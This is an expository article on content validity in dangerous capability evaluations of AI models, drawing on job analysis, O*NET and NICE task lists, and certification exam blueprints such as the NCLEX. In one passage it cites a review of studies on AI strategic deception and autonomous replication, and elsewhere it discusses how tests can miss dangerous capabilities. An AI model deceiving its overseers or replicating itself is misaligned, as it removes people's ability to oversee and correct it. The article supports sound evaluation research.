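# Content validity in dangerous capability evaluations: what job analysis offers and what current tests cover

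## What a dangerous capability test claims, and what content validity asks of it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. The usual subjects are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. In many of these tests, as in other AI benchmarks, evaluators give a model a set of tasks and count how many it solves. People then use the count to draw conclusions about much more than those tasks.

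A test's domain is the full set of tasks, knowledge or skills from which the test should sample. Content validity is the degree to which the tasks in the test represent that domain. To establish it, psychologists who build tests for jobs have long used job analysis, the systematic study of what people do in a job and what doing it requires. AI evaluators face the same problem with less evidence, since much of the harmful work they worry about is rare, secret or has never happened.

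In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it loosens a constraint that stands between some actor and some harm. By this definition, solving hard problems does not by itself make a model dangerous. The danger also depends heavily on the actor. A state laboratory already has staff, equipment and materials, so a model may supply the last thing it lacks, while a novice with the same model still lacks nearly everything else. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other tools.

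### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers do much of the testing themselves before release. Specialist firms and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models.

Anthropic publishes a long account of its tests, called a system card, with each release of its Claude models, so it is fairly easy to follow how test results lead to decisions. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), in May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the level of uplift that its policy tied to stricter safeguards, and it released the model under those safeguards.

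By September 2026 the procedure had more parts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares the model with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need for a new weapon. Anthropic used automated tests, uplift trials and red teaming, in which people try to get harmful help from the model. It treated Mythos 5.1 as over the lower threshold, while acknowledging that this is hard to say with full confidence, and put classifiers and access controls in place. It judged the model to be under the higher threshold, again with some uncertainty, but still restricted access to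 some research biology. Anthropic released the same model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, with more of its abilities blocked.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, agreed with the verdict on the higher threshold. But it objected that the verdict relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check.

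Thresholds do not determine every release decision. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, the company kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because of a separate judgement about its cyber capabilities, although the policy did not require it to do so.

### From solved tasks to possible harm

Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, a firm that evaluates models for security risks, recommend designing a dangerous capability test backwards from the decision it will serve (*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, 2025). The designer starts with that decision, sets out the threat model (who might attack what), picks the capabilities that would make a critical difference to that attacker, and then fixes the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. In their example, a decision maker worries about software developers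 with no security training attacking critical infrastructure. Once the decision maker narrows the worry to insiders, the test can leave out general programming, because these attackers can already program, and researching the target from outside, because they work there. It should focus on moving from one machine to another inside the network. The domain to test therefore depends on the attacker, even when the attack is the same.

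Someone who reads a score has to reason in the other direction, from the solved tasks to a general capability, from the capability to real help for a particular attacker, and from that help to a harm that would otherwise have been out of reach. Gekker and colleagues show that even the first of these inferences can fail. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can discover new software vulnerabilities. They give it code with a flaw in it and ask for a hidden piece of text that the flaw makes accessible. The model may recall the solution if the task was in its training data, or look the flaw up if it has web access. Either way, the evaluators learn something about exploiting known flaws and nothing about finding new ones. They can cut off the internet, but then the test is less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

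Anthropic has a related doubt about one of its own biology tests. An automated grader applies five criteria to a model's designs for ten targets, and Mythos 5.1 met all five for one target. Anthropic warns that the grader may pass designs that would not work and reject workable approaches, and it plans to drop the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues more generally that developers print test results beside safety conclusions in their system cards but rarely explain the reasoning between them explicitly enough to limit what anyone may conclude.

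### Content, criterion and construct validity

Psychologists have names for the ways in which that reasoning can hold or fail, and a driving test is a convenient example.

Suppose the examiner holds the whole driving test in an empty car park. The candidate parks, reverses and turns, but never meets a junction, a pedestrian or a wet road. The test has low content validity, however carefully the examiner marks the parking. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, frames the question as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of its subject or only a part that is easy to measure, as parking is here.

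Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores agree with an outside measure of real performance. For a driving test, that measure could be crashes. A researcher would follow people for some years after the test and see whether those with higher scores had fewer crashes.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as safe driving. If candidates pass a driving test because they rehearsed the examiner's usual route, their marks reflect memory of the route rather than safe driving. To check construct validity, researchers test whether marks correlate with other measures of safe driving, such as an instructor's ratings (convergent evidence), and not with something unrelated, such as reading speed (discriminant evidence). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model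 evaluations* (2026) applies the same check to AI. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate to some extent.

A test can give consistent scores and still leave out much of its subject. The car park examiner might give the same candidate the same mark every time, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, makes the same point about benchmarks with stable scores.

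*Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* recounts critics' complaint that the evidence for content validity was subjective and tended to confirm what the test's makers hoped. The evidence came from experts who sometimes had a stake in the test, and it didn't use anyone's actual scores. The complaint also applies well to a company that writes a test for its own model and then decides whether to release that model. The natural remedy would be criterion evidence, which would show whether scores predict real attacks, but nobody can let people carry out attacks with AI help to collect it. Substitutes such as laboratory trials can provide part of that evidence.

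Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that in cases like this, where testers have to forgo a criterion study, they can rely more on other evidence, including the relevance of what they test to the performance they care about. That makes it quite important to define the domain correctly when testing for dangerous capabilities.

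### Two ways for a test to go wrong

Messick named two main faults in assessments and held that every assessment has some of both. The first is under-representation, where a test leaves out important parts of its domain. The second is that scores vary for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure, which can make them too low or too high. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves, while a reading test built on a well-known passage gives inflated marks to anyone who already knows it.

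Both problems have equivalents in AI testing. A model that has seen the tasks in training is like the reader who already knows the passage. Refusals work like the difficult prose, because a model that declines to answer a biology question scores badly whether or not it knows the answer. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1 and took several of its scores from an earlier version without refusal training. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from studies of people working with AI, where the outcome measure may cover only the part of the work that the AI makes easier, or where fluent and wordy answers may raise marks without any gain in skill.

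Messick conceded that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill in explaining mathematics, for example, is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of some broader mathematical ability. Whether a model's refusals are relevant also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Refusals distort the result if evaluators want to know what the model could do for someone who has removed its safeguards, but they should count if evaluators want to know what an ordinary user can get out of it.

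Messick wanted a test's tasks to be relevant to the domain and also to represent it, so that every important part appears. Job analysis was one of the methods he listed for finding the domain's boundaries. A task can be important because people in the field actually do it or because it separates experts from everyone else, and he noted that the two criteria usually lead to different tasks. He also saw that depth conflicts with breadth, because long, realistic tasks take so much time that a test can include only a few. This conflict has become sharper with AI agents.

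### Validity belongs to an interpretation

On Messick's account, validity is a property of how people interpret and use a benchmark's scores, not of the benchmark itself. The same driving test, with the same tasks and marks, may be good enough for issuing ordinary licences but useless for choosing ambulance drivers.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this into a procedure. Michael Kane, then at the American College Testing Program, proposed that testers write out the whole argument that leads from a score to a conclusion or a decision, with its assumptions, and then look for evidence where the argument is most doubtful. Without such a plan, he warned, people collect whatever evidence is convenient. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, lists four inferences that the argument has to make:

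1. Scoring turns what a candidate did into a mark. For an AI test this is the work of the grader.
2. Generalisation takes the mark on these tasks as a sign of performance on all the tasks the test could have included.
3. Extrapolation takes performance under test conditions as a sign of performance in the world.
4. Implications lead from there to a decision, such as a licence, or a release with extra safeguards.

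Content validity matters most in the generalisation step. *Validation of educational assessments* lists the sampling strategy and sample size as evidence for this step, and gives the example of a test blueprint, which specifies how much of a test goes to each part of the domain.

Suppose a domain has 100 equally important tasks, and a test covers 40 of them, chosen because they were easy to automate. A model solves 10 and scores 25%. Over the whole domain it could be solving anything from 10%, if it fails all 60 untested tasks, to 70%, if it solves them all. Running the test again would not narrow that range, but a random sample of 40 tasks would have, because the untested tasks would then differ from the tested ones only by chance.

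### How AI researchers have taken this up

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI evaluation in a framework that starts from the claim someone wants to make. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The further the claim is from what was measured, the more evidence it needs. The paper recommends checking content validity and external validity (whether a result holds in other settings) for every claim. Criterion validity becomes especially important when the claim concerns some other measurable performance, and construct validity when it concerns an abstract ability. This differs from Messick's approach, which treated every kind of evidence as part of construct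 validity.

Their main case is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They note that having experts write the questions helps, but that missing topics or too much weight on some subfields could undermine even the narrow claim that a model can answer questions of this type. They recommend mapping the content systematically. Coverage also matters legally, because Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

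*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) applied the framework to 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three authors independently rated each study for construct, content and external validity, and settled differences by majority vote. No study reached high external validity. The paper calls loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, and attributes the weakness to the tests rather than to reassuring results. It adds that responsible researchers may never be able to create realistic enough conditions to test for the most dangerous properties.

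*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest review of AI testing practice. It covers 445 articles that introduced a language model benchmark, selected from 46,114 published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts coded these articles against a fixed set of questions. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten articles had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it should.

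The figures on where tasks came from bear most directly on content validity. Bean and colleagues report that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, while 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 38.2% for benchmarks and exams combined, which cannot be right if the first figure is.) Of all the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their tasks from whatever was readily available, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks. The paper uses AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how reusing existing material can do harm. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

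Most papers in the review had one main reviewer, and when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect). The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include many dangerous capability evaluations. Its figures therefore describe practices in the research community around those evaluations, and practices inside the companies may be better or worse.

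### Which way the errors run

Whether a wrong score is too high or too low matters more in a dangerous capability test than in most benchmarks. If a test leaves out tasks that an attacker needs and the model can do, a dangerous model can look safe. A harmless model can look dangerous if the tasks are easy or irrelevant, such as puzzles with published solutions. Gekker and colleagues write that missing a dangerous capability can lead to decisions that carry serious risk. They add that an over-strict test leads to needless limits on useful models, and that people may have stopped trusting the tests by the time a real danger turns up.

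Irrelevant difficulty, such as a refusal or an awkward answer format, hides danger just as missing tasks do. But missing tasks can also exaggerate danger, when they are the ones the model cannot help with. For example, a written biology test leaves out bench work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by practice. A high score on such a test may overstate what a novice could achieve with the model's help.

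*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that most AI risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case. One likely reason is that a model that solves a new task has shown that it can, but a model that fails may only have had poor prompts, poor tools or too little computing time. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspected a similar problem in one automated biology test, where they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

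Coverage therefore matters more for showing that a model cannot help with an attack than for showing that it can. One route that works from start to finish is enough to show that it can help, but to show that it cannot, evaluators have to examine every route a capable attacker might take, or find a step that all the routes share and that the model cannot help with. Anthropic's verdict on the higher threshold was a claim that the model cannot help, based on the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take real expertise to catch. Whether those weaknesses would stop a determined team depends on what each step of the work requires, which evaluators cannot know without a list of the steps.

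## How a job is broken down into a list of tasks

Psychologists who analyse jobs know how to list a job's tasks, at least for legal work that they can watch and ask about. One detailed account, the National Academies' *The Development of Job Performance Measures*, covers the US military's project to develop hands-on tests for its jobs. It defines a task as a piece of work with a goal and a clear beginning and end. A task starts with a prompt such as an order, a warning light or the end of the previous task, and it finishes when the worker reaches the goal.

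### Gathering and sorting the tasks

Analysts often begin with documents. The Marine Corps already had written standards that set out the tasks in each job, so its researchers only had to add detail. They divided five grenade launcher tasks into 12 subtasks, identified 19 separate actions in the subtasks, and listed the steps in each action. The Air Force had no such standards, so its analysts watched people at work, did parts of the job themselves, and interviewed workers and supervisors.

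The analysts then write down each task in a standard form, often a short sentence with a person, a verb and an object, such as "a rifleman aims the weapon". They try to include everything at first, so the list has overlaps, tasks that new equipment is making obsolete, and tasks that people do in only a few places. The analysts then cut it down to the essential job. They cut it again later, when they decide what they can test, because some tasks need expensive equipment and others are unsafe.

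Keeping these two cuts separate helps because, after the second one, the analysts still know which tasks belong to the job but not to the test, and they can tell readers what the score leaves out. Evaluators who start with whatever tasks are easiest to run never had a full list of the job's tasks, so they can't tell how much their test is missing.

Once the list is clean, analysts can turn it into a questionnaire, called a task inventory, and send it to the people who do the job. The Air Force's inventory for jet engine mechanics had 28 questions about the mechanic's background and 559 about tasks. Mechanics ticked the tasks they performed and, where asked, filled in the time they spent. A set of computer programs called CODAP then summarised who did which tasks, for how long and on which aircraft. Other inventories include questions about how important a task is or how hard it is to learn.

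The last step is to link the tasks to the knowledge, skills and abilities they require. Analysts can use a ready-made list, such as the psychologist Edwin Fleishman's list of about 52 general abilities, or write one for the job, as Army researchers did by combining several existing lists. A tester who cannot give a task to the test-taker can then use these links to ask about the knowledge it requires instead.

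That substitution has risks. The National Academies call the step from observed behaviour to underlying ability a "giant leap", and describe a newer method, cognitive task analysis, that replaces it with a close study of the rules and background knowledge people use during a task. The links between behaviour and ability also come from studying people, so they may not hold for language models. For example, a mechanic who can explain a repair can probably do it, but a language model may be able to explain the repair without being able to do it.

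### Critical incidents

A task inventory lists every task, including those that nobody gets wrong. The critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan set out in 1954, instead collects examples of someone doing the job notably well or badly. Analysts ask workers or supervisors to recall such occasions and describe what led up to each one, what the person did and what happened as a result. They then sort the accounts by the kind of behaviour involved.

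In a security team, a task inventory might show that everyone checks alerts daily and considers this important. Critical incidents might show that good analysts, unlike their peers, notice when an alert only looks routine. The two methods correspond roughly to Messick's two reasons for calling a task important: people in the field do it, or it separates experts from everyone else.

Collecting incidents can also reveal events too rare for a survey to pick up, and it doesn't require a large workforce, only people who remember what happened. But people remember dramatic episodes better than ordinary ones, and a collection of stories doesn't show how much of the job each kind of behaviour takes up. An analyst who needs to cover the whole domain would do better to start with an inventory and then add incidents.

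### O*NET

The US Department of Labor sponsors O*NET, a public database of occupations. The current version, 31.0, has 18,838 task statements, each belonging to one occupation, according to its *Task Statements* file. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a study of which jobs AI could speed up, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted 923 occupations in version 30.2, from February 2026. These counts give an average of about 20 statements per occupation, compared with the 559 task questions that the Air Force had for jet engine mechanics alone.

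O*NET gets many of its ratings from workers, through surveys at their workplaces. Where an occupation is new, has few workers or is hard to find, it uses occupation experts instead. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) requires an expert to have worked in the occupation for at least a year, to have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and to have had experience with the occupation in the past six months. These requirements don't guarantee that experts agree with one another or that their ratings are accurate.

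The ratings use three scales: relevance, importance and frequency. The *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations and has fields for the sample size, the standard error, a 95% confidence interval and a warning when a rating is imprecise. None of the scales measures difficulty, and a task can be important and frequent without being hard, so an evaluator can't tell from the ratings which tasks would stop a novice.

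A task counts as core if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant to their job and its mean importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale. All other rated tasks are supplemental. A task that only half the workers do is therefore supplemental, even if everyone who does it gives it the top importance rating. This rule seems reasonable for describing a typical worker, but less so for a team of specialists, where the whole project may depend on a task that only one member does.

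Each task statement belongs to a single occupation, so analysts need broader categories to compare occupations. O*NET has three levels of these categories. Each task links to one or more detailed work activities, each detailed activity belongs to an intermediate one, and each intermediate activity belongs to one of 41 generalized activities. In version 30.3, *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* listed 2,087 detailed activities and *GWAs to IWAs* listed 332 intermediate ones. *Tasks to DWAs*, from version 31.0, has 24,087 links between tasks and detailed activities, or about 1.3 per task.

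Singulariki's *Analyze security of systems, network, or data*, a page on a site that republishes the database, traces one detailed activity upwards. Ten tasks in four occupations fall under it. It belongs to the intermediate activity of analysing the performance of systems or equipment, which belongs to the generalized activity "Analyzing Data or Information", where security is no longer mentioned. A test could involve every generalized activity in an occupation and still miss most of its tasks, so anyone who reports how much of an occupation a test covers has to name the level.

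### Two security occupations

O*NET lists 11 core tasks for information security analysts, who protect an organisation's computers, and 22 for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The O*NET website converts the five-point importance ratings to a 0–100 scale, on which the cut-off of 3.0 becomes 50.

| Occupation | Task statement | Importance |
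|---|---|---|
| Information security analyst | "Monitor current reports of computer viruses to determine when to update virus protection systems." | 81 |
| Information security analyst | "Document computer security and emergency measures policies, procedures, and tests." | 74 |
| Penetration tester | "Document penetration test findings." | 96 |
| Penetration tester | "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests." | 94 |
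| Penetration tester | "Develop infiltration tests that exploit device vulnerabilities." | 71 |

The analysts' core tasks all score between 70 and 85, a range too narrow to help a test designer much in deciding what to leave out. The profile also rates skills and knowledge for the occupation as a whole. Reading comprehension scores 75, while programming scores only 41, the same as persuasion.

Penetration testing is the job in the database closest to attack work, and its highest-rated task is writing up the results. At least six of its 22 tasks consist of reports, presentations, company policy or discussions with the client's staff. Trying to gain access to networks, applications or computers is rated 84. These ratings may be right for the job, since a client who pays for a test wants the report. But they would be poor weights for a test of what a criminal could do, since criminals don't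 have to report their results to a client.

The ratings may also come from few people. Most of the page's percentages for questions about working conditions are consistent with about 20 respondents.

### The NICE Framework

Cybersecurity has its own, more detailed task list. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, which is a set of short statements. Task statements describe work to be done, and knowledge and skill statements describe what someone has to know or be able to do to complete it. NIST's *NICE Framework* (2025) gives totals of 942 tasks, 631 knowledge statements and 538 skills.

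NIST groups these statements into 41 work roles. A work role is an area of responsibility and need not be anyone's whole job, so the framework can also describe the work of legal advisers and project managers who have some cybersecurity responsibilities. Employers and training providers use the framework as a shared vocabulary. Unlike O*NET, it doesn't include survey ratings of how often people do each task or how important the task is, so a test designer who wanted to weight the tasks would have to collect those ratings.

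The NICE work roles fall into five categories: oversight and governance, design and development, implementation and operation, protection and defense, and investigation. There is no category for offensive operations. The US Defense Department has its own Cyber Workforce Framework. NIST's *Cybersecurity Skills and Workforce Frameworks* lists NICE under cybersecurity and the Defense Department's framework under a wider "cyber-related" heading. NIST does not specify there which offensive roles appear only in the military framework.

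The Defense Department also describes a role by its tasks. Its *722 Information Systems Security Manager* marks each task as core or additional. That role is also defensive, and its core tasks include advising senior managers on risk. If an evaluator used NICE as the domain for a test of attack ability, the listed tasks would be mostly defensive and supporting work. Some would still be useful, since defenders also look for weaknesses, but the evaluator would need another source for the missing attack tasks.

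### Where task lists go wrong

The statements in a task list can cover very different amounts of work. The Air Force's inventory for jet engine mechanics gave one line each to "Cut stencils" and "Remove or install engines in aircraft". An older version of O*NET's list for information security analysts, which the careers site VAView reproduces in *Information Security Analysts*, had a supplemental task about maintaining cryptologic systems for a naval fleet alongside very general ones about documenting policies. Some statements also combine several tasks. One of the analysts' core tasks includes both risk assessments and tests of the data processing system, so it is hard to say whether an exam on only the system tests covers that task.

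A simple count of covered task statements can mislead. If an analyst split one large task into five, a test without that task would seem to cover less of the job, though neither the test nor the job had changed. Weighting tasks by working time can reduce this problem. Mouchel and colleagues use shares of working time that two of them had estimated from survey answers on relevance and frequency. If the time estimates are good, a task split into five keeps roughly the same total weight.

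The wording of the questions is another weakness. Handel (2016) reviewed the O*NET model and found that the survey items and response options are often vague or too complex. He also found that the answers have generally sensible correlations with wages, so they do carry information. But these correlations give a test designer little reason to trust the rating of any single task.

Task statements and ratings also go out of date. According to My Next Move's *Data sources for Penetration Testers*, the statements for that job on the government's careers site as of version 30.3 (May 2026) were written by analysts in 2020, when language models could do very little hacking. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that the August 2026 update brought new task ratings for 205 occupations. Version 29.0 had updated 101 occupations with data from workers and experts, according to the programme's *Office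 of Management and Budget Clearance* page. At one update of either size a year, covering all 912 occupations with this kind of data would take roughly four and a half to nine years. The programme does add "emerging tasks" between rounds, and the latest update did so for 49 occupations.

Rare tasks are a harder problem when the aim is to assess danger. The National Academies warn that people may do a critical task so seldom that an observer never sees it, or sees it only in a crisis, when it is difficult to interpret. Other critical tasks, such as working out why a complex machine has failed, happen mostly in the worker's head. Observing for longer would help catch rare tasks but would not help much with mental ones.

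Later users of the data can make this worse. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, kept only tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. That suited their question about what workers want AI to do for them. Weighting by time has a similar effect, because a task that takes up a thousandth of the working year gets a thousandth of the weight, even if the whole job depends on it.

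Analysts can keep rare but important tasks on the list by letting importance count on its own. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, has published a template for job descriptions that draws the essential functions from tasks that score at least 3.0 for frequency or at least 4.0 for criticality. A task that comes up once in five years can therefore qualify if it is critical enough. Dangerous capability evaluations need such a rule more than most job analyses do, because the steps at which an attacker gets stuck may take very little time.

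These lists also describe lawful, typical work. A penetration tester has permission to attack, a contract and usually a deadline. None of the 22 core tasks involves escaping the police or collecting a ransom. The ratings are averages over ordinary members of an occupation, while an evaluator may worry most about a few unusually skilled or determined people. Better surveys would not fix this, because the people whose work matters most would not answer them. Job analysis can still provide the procedure for breaking a job into tasks, and the lists can provide the tasks that lawful and unlawful work share.

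### Drafting task lists with language models

Writing a task inventory takes a lot of expert time, and some job analysts have begun to use a language model to write the first draft. In version 29.3, O*NET added task statements about drones for 55 occupations, from a source that combines AI with subject-matter experts, according to *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. O*NET has since used a similar combination to rate work styles, such as attention to detail, in 891 occupations. It still relies on workers and occupational experts to rate the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks.

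SIOP has published a set of prompts for the whole procedure. The first prompt instructs a model to extract tasks from job descriptions, manuals and performance reviews, write each one as an action, an object and a purpose, and flag anything ambiguous for an expert. The model should produce 15 to 50 tasks. A later prompt instructs it to use the checked task list to derive the knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics that the job requires, and to link each to at least one task. A psychologist checks the output after each step for problems such as tasks that are too broad or too narrow and critical tasks that the model missed.

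Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the first draft of the SIOP article as a demonstration, but the article has no data on how accurate the resulting inventories are. Under the article's rules, the model must not infer any task that the documents do not mention. This protects against invented tasks, but it also means that the draft will lack whatever people never wrote down, including much of the tacit knowledge in a job. The psychologist has to fill these gaps when checking for missing tasks. This is probably the hardest check to do well, because the psychologist has to think of tasks that are not in the draft.

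If evaluators use a language model to draft the list of tasks for a dangerous capability test and then test similar models on it, the list may omit a step because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The tested models would probably have failed at that step too, so their scores would be too high. Experts who write their own list before they see the model's draft would be more likely to notice the gap.

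## How certification bodies turn a task list into an exam

A task list can run to hundreds of entries, and a test can cover only some of them. Licensing and certification bodies use a blueprint to decide what the test covers and how much weight each part gets. They base the blueprint on a practice analysis, their name for a job analysis of a profession. The US licence exam for registered nurses, the NCLEX-RN, is a convenient example because its owner, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), publishes its surveys and the exam's weights.

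### Rating the tasks

For NCSBN's *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025), a panel of ten nurses wrote 149 activity statements, such as "Perform postmortem care". They worked from job descriptions, performance evaluations, earlier lists, and logs in which newly licensed nurses recorded what they did at work. They tried to give every statement about the same level of detail.

NCSBN then sent a survey to a random sample of 23,747 nurses who had recently passed the exam. It split the statements among six versions of the survey, so each nurse had to rate only 24 or 25. It received 3,897 usable responses, a response rate of 16.5%, or about 650 nurses per statement. Such a low rate would matter if the nurses who replied did different work from the rest, so NCSBN also surveyed nurses who had not replied. They gave similar ratings, although a few of the frequencies differed.

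The nurses answered three questions about each activity: how often they had done it on their last working day (from zero to "5 times or more"), how important it was for clients' safety (from 1 to 5), and how relevant it was to clinical judgement (from 1 to 4). They could also mark an activity as never coming up where they worked. Only 21.9% worked where nurses cared for clients during pregnancy or labour.

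### Turning ratings into weights

Weighting an exam by importance can produce a very different test from weighting it by frequency. Average importance ran from 3.35 to 4.91, so if weights followed importance, the top activity would count for less than one and a half times as much as the bottom one. Average frequency ran from 0.59 to 4.88, so if weights followed frequency, the top activity would count for more than eight times as much. Nurses rated reporting unsafe practice by colleagues as slightly more important than using approved terminology in their notes (4.59 against 4.35). But they used the terminology more than twice as often as they reported unsafe practice, so a blueprint based on frequency would give it more than twice the weight.

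NCSBN sets weights for eight broad categories of activity. The practice analysis also asked nurses how they divided their time among these categories. NCSBN's *NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) gives each category's share of the exam questions.

| Category | Share of nurses' time | Share of exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Management of care | 15.1% | 15–21% |
| Safety and infection prevention and control | 12.2% | 10–16% |
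| Health promotion and maintenance | 11.4% | 6–12% |
| Psychosocial integrity | 11.2% | 6–12% |
| Basic care and comfort | 12.3% | 6–12% |
| Pharmacological and parenteral therapies | 12.1% | 13–19% |
| Reduction of risk potential | 11.8% | 9–15% |
| Physiological adaptation | 14.0% | 11–17% |

Nurses spend about as much time on basic care as on medication, but medication gets roughly twice as many questions, presumably because medication errors can do more harm. *2026 NCLEX-RN and 2026 NCLEX-PN Test Plans* (Tillman, 2025) lists the practice analysis, the judgement of expert panellists and feedback from nursing regulators as the grounds for the current plan. The regulators' delegates also vote on the plan. The survey is therefore only one influence on the weights, and NCSBN kept all the percentages from the 2023 plan.

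Other bodies use a formula. The Department of Defense's *Generating Weights for Certification Objectives Listed in Certification Blueprint* (2015) tells certification programmes to have five to ten experts rate the importance of each objective from 1 to 5. Each objective then gets a score of

P × M × (3 − S),

where P is the share of experts who rated it 3 or higher, M is the mean rating and S is the standard deviation. Dividing an objective's score by the total for all objectives gives its weight. The experts then review the weights and adjust them if necessary.

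This formula penalises disagreement heavily. If ten experts all rate an objective 3 ("important"), it scores 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. If five of them rate another objective 5 ("critical") and five rate it 2, it scores 0.5 × 3.5 × 1.5, or about 2.6. The second objective gets less than a third of the weight of the first, even though half the panel considers it critical. That may be sensible for an ordinary job, where disagreement can mean that a task matters only in some posts. It would be risky in a test for dangerous capabilities, because the experts who gave the 5 might be the only ones who had attempted the task.

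Levine, Ash and Bennett concluded in 1980 that the step from job data to exam content might have more influence on an exam than the choice of job analysis method. They had compared four very different methods and found that all four led to similar exam content. Amanda Clauser and Mark Raymond describe the comparison in a handbook on credentialing exams.

Accreditation rules leave this step fairly open. A certification exam needs "some sort of job task analysis" to get accreditation from bodies such as the NCCA or ANAB, according to *What is Job Task Analysis?*, a page by the testing company Assessment Systems. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three US professional associations publish jointly, also treat practice analysis as the usual basis for a licensing exam's blueprint. Accreditation is therefore some evidence that an exam's owner has studied the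 job, but two accredited exams for the same job could still have quite different weights.

### Writing and choosing the questions

Nursing instructors write the questions for the NCLEX, and a separate panel of practising nurses checks that each one is accurate and reflects current entry-level work. NCSBN then includes new questions, unscored, in real candidates' exams to measure how hard they are. According to ATI (2026), a test-preparation company, candidates get between 85 and 150 questions, including 15 unscored ones.

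A computer assembles a different exam for each candidate. For each question, it picks the category that will bring the exam closest to the blueprint's percentages, then a question in that category that the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, based on the answers so far. After the minimum number of questions, the exam ends as soon as there is 95% certainty that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. Most candidates' exams end under this rule, and the rest continue until the candidate reaches the maximum number of questions or runs out of time.

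The shortest exam has 70 scored questions, so a category weighted at 6–12% gets about four to eight. Even the longest exam, with 135, has fewer scored questions than there are activity statements, so judging a candidate by a pass always means inferring from a sample.

Certification bodies also often infer from what candidates know whether they can do the job. Davis-Becker and Muckle mention that crane operators have to pass both a written and a practical exam, while an electrical contractor can get a licence on a written exam alone. Clauser and Raymond explain in the same handbook that most credentialing exams are closer to the electrical contractor's, testing the knowledge a task requires rather than the task itself.

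NCSBN repeats the practice analysis every three years and does a smaller check in the years between. According to NCSBN's *Test Plans*, the current plan runs from April 2026 to March 2029. The nurses answered the survey in spring 2024, so their ratings will be almost five years old when the plan expires.

### A hands-on test for Navy radio operators

In the Job Performance Measurement Project, the four US military services built hands-on tests that tried to test the work itself. They wanted to find out whether their enlistment exam, the ASVAB, predicted how well recruits would do their jobs. The main difficulty was time. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), some military jobs had up to 800 tasks, and a test of six to eight hours had room for 15 to 30.

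The Navy's test for radio operators began with a list of 500 tasks. According to the National Academies chapter on building the tests, two senior trainers removed those that were not specific to the job, such as standing for inspection, and 17 supervisors then merged or split the rest, leaving 124. Sixteen experts sorted the 124 tasks, written on cards, into piles of similar work. The researchers used these piles to identify four areas: preparing and processing messages (69 tasks), setting up equipment (23), maintaining it (21) and handling secure messages (11).

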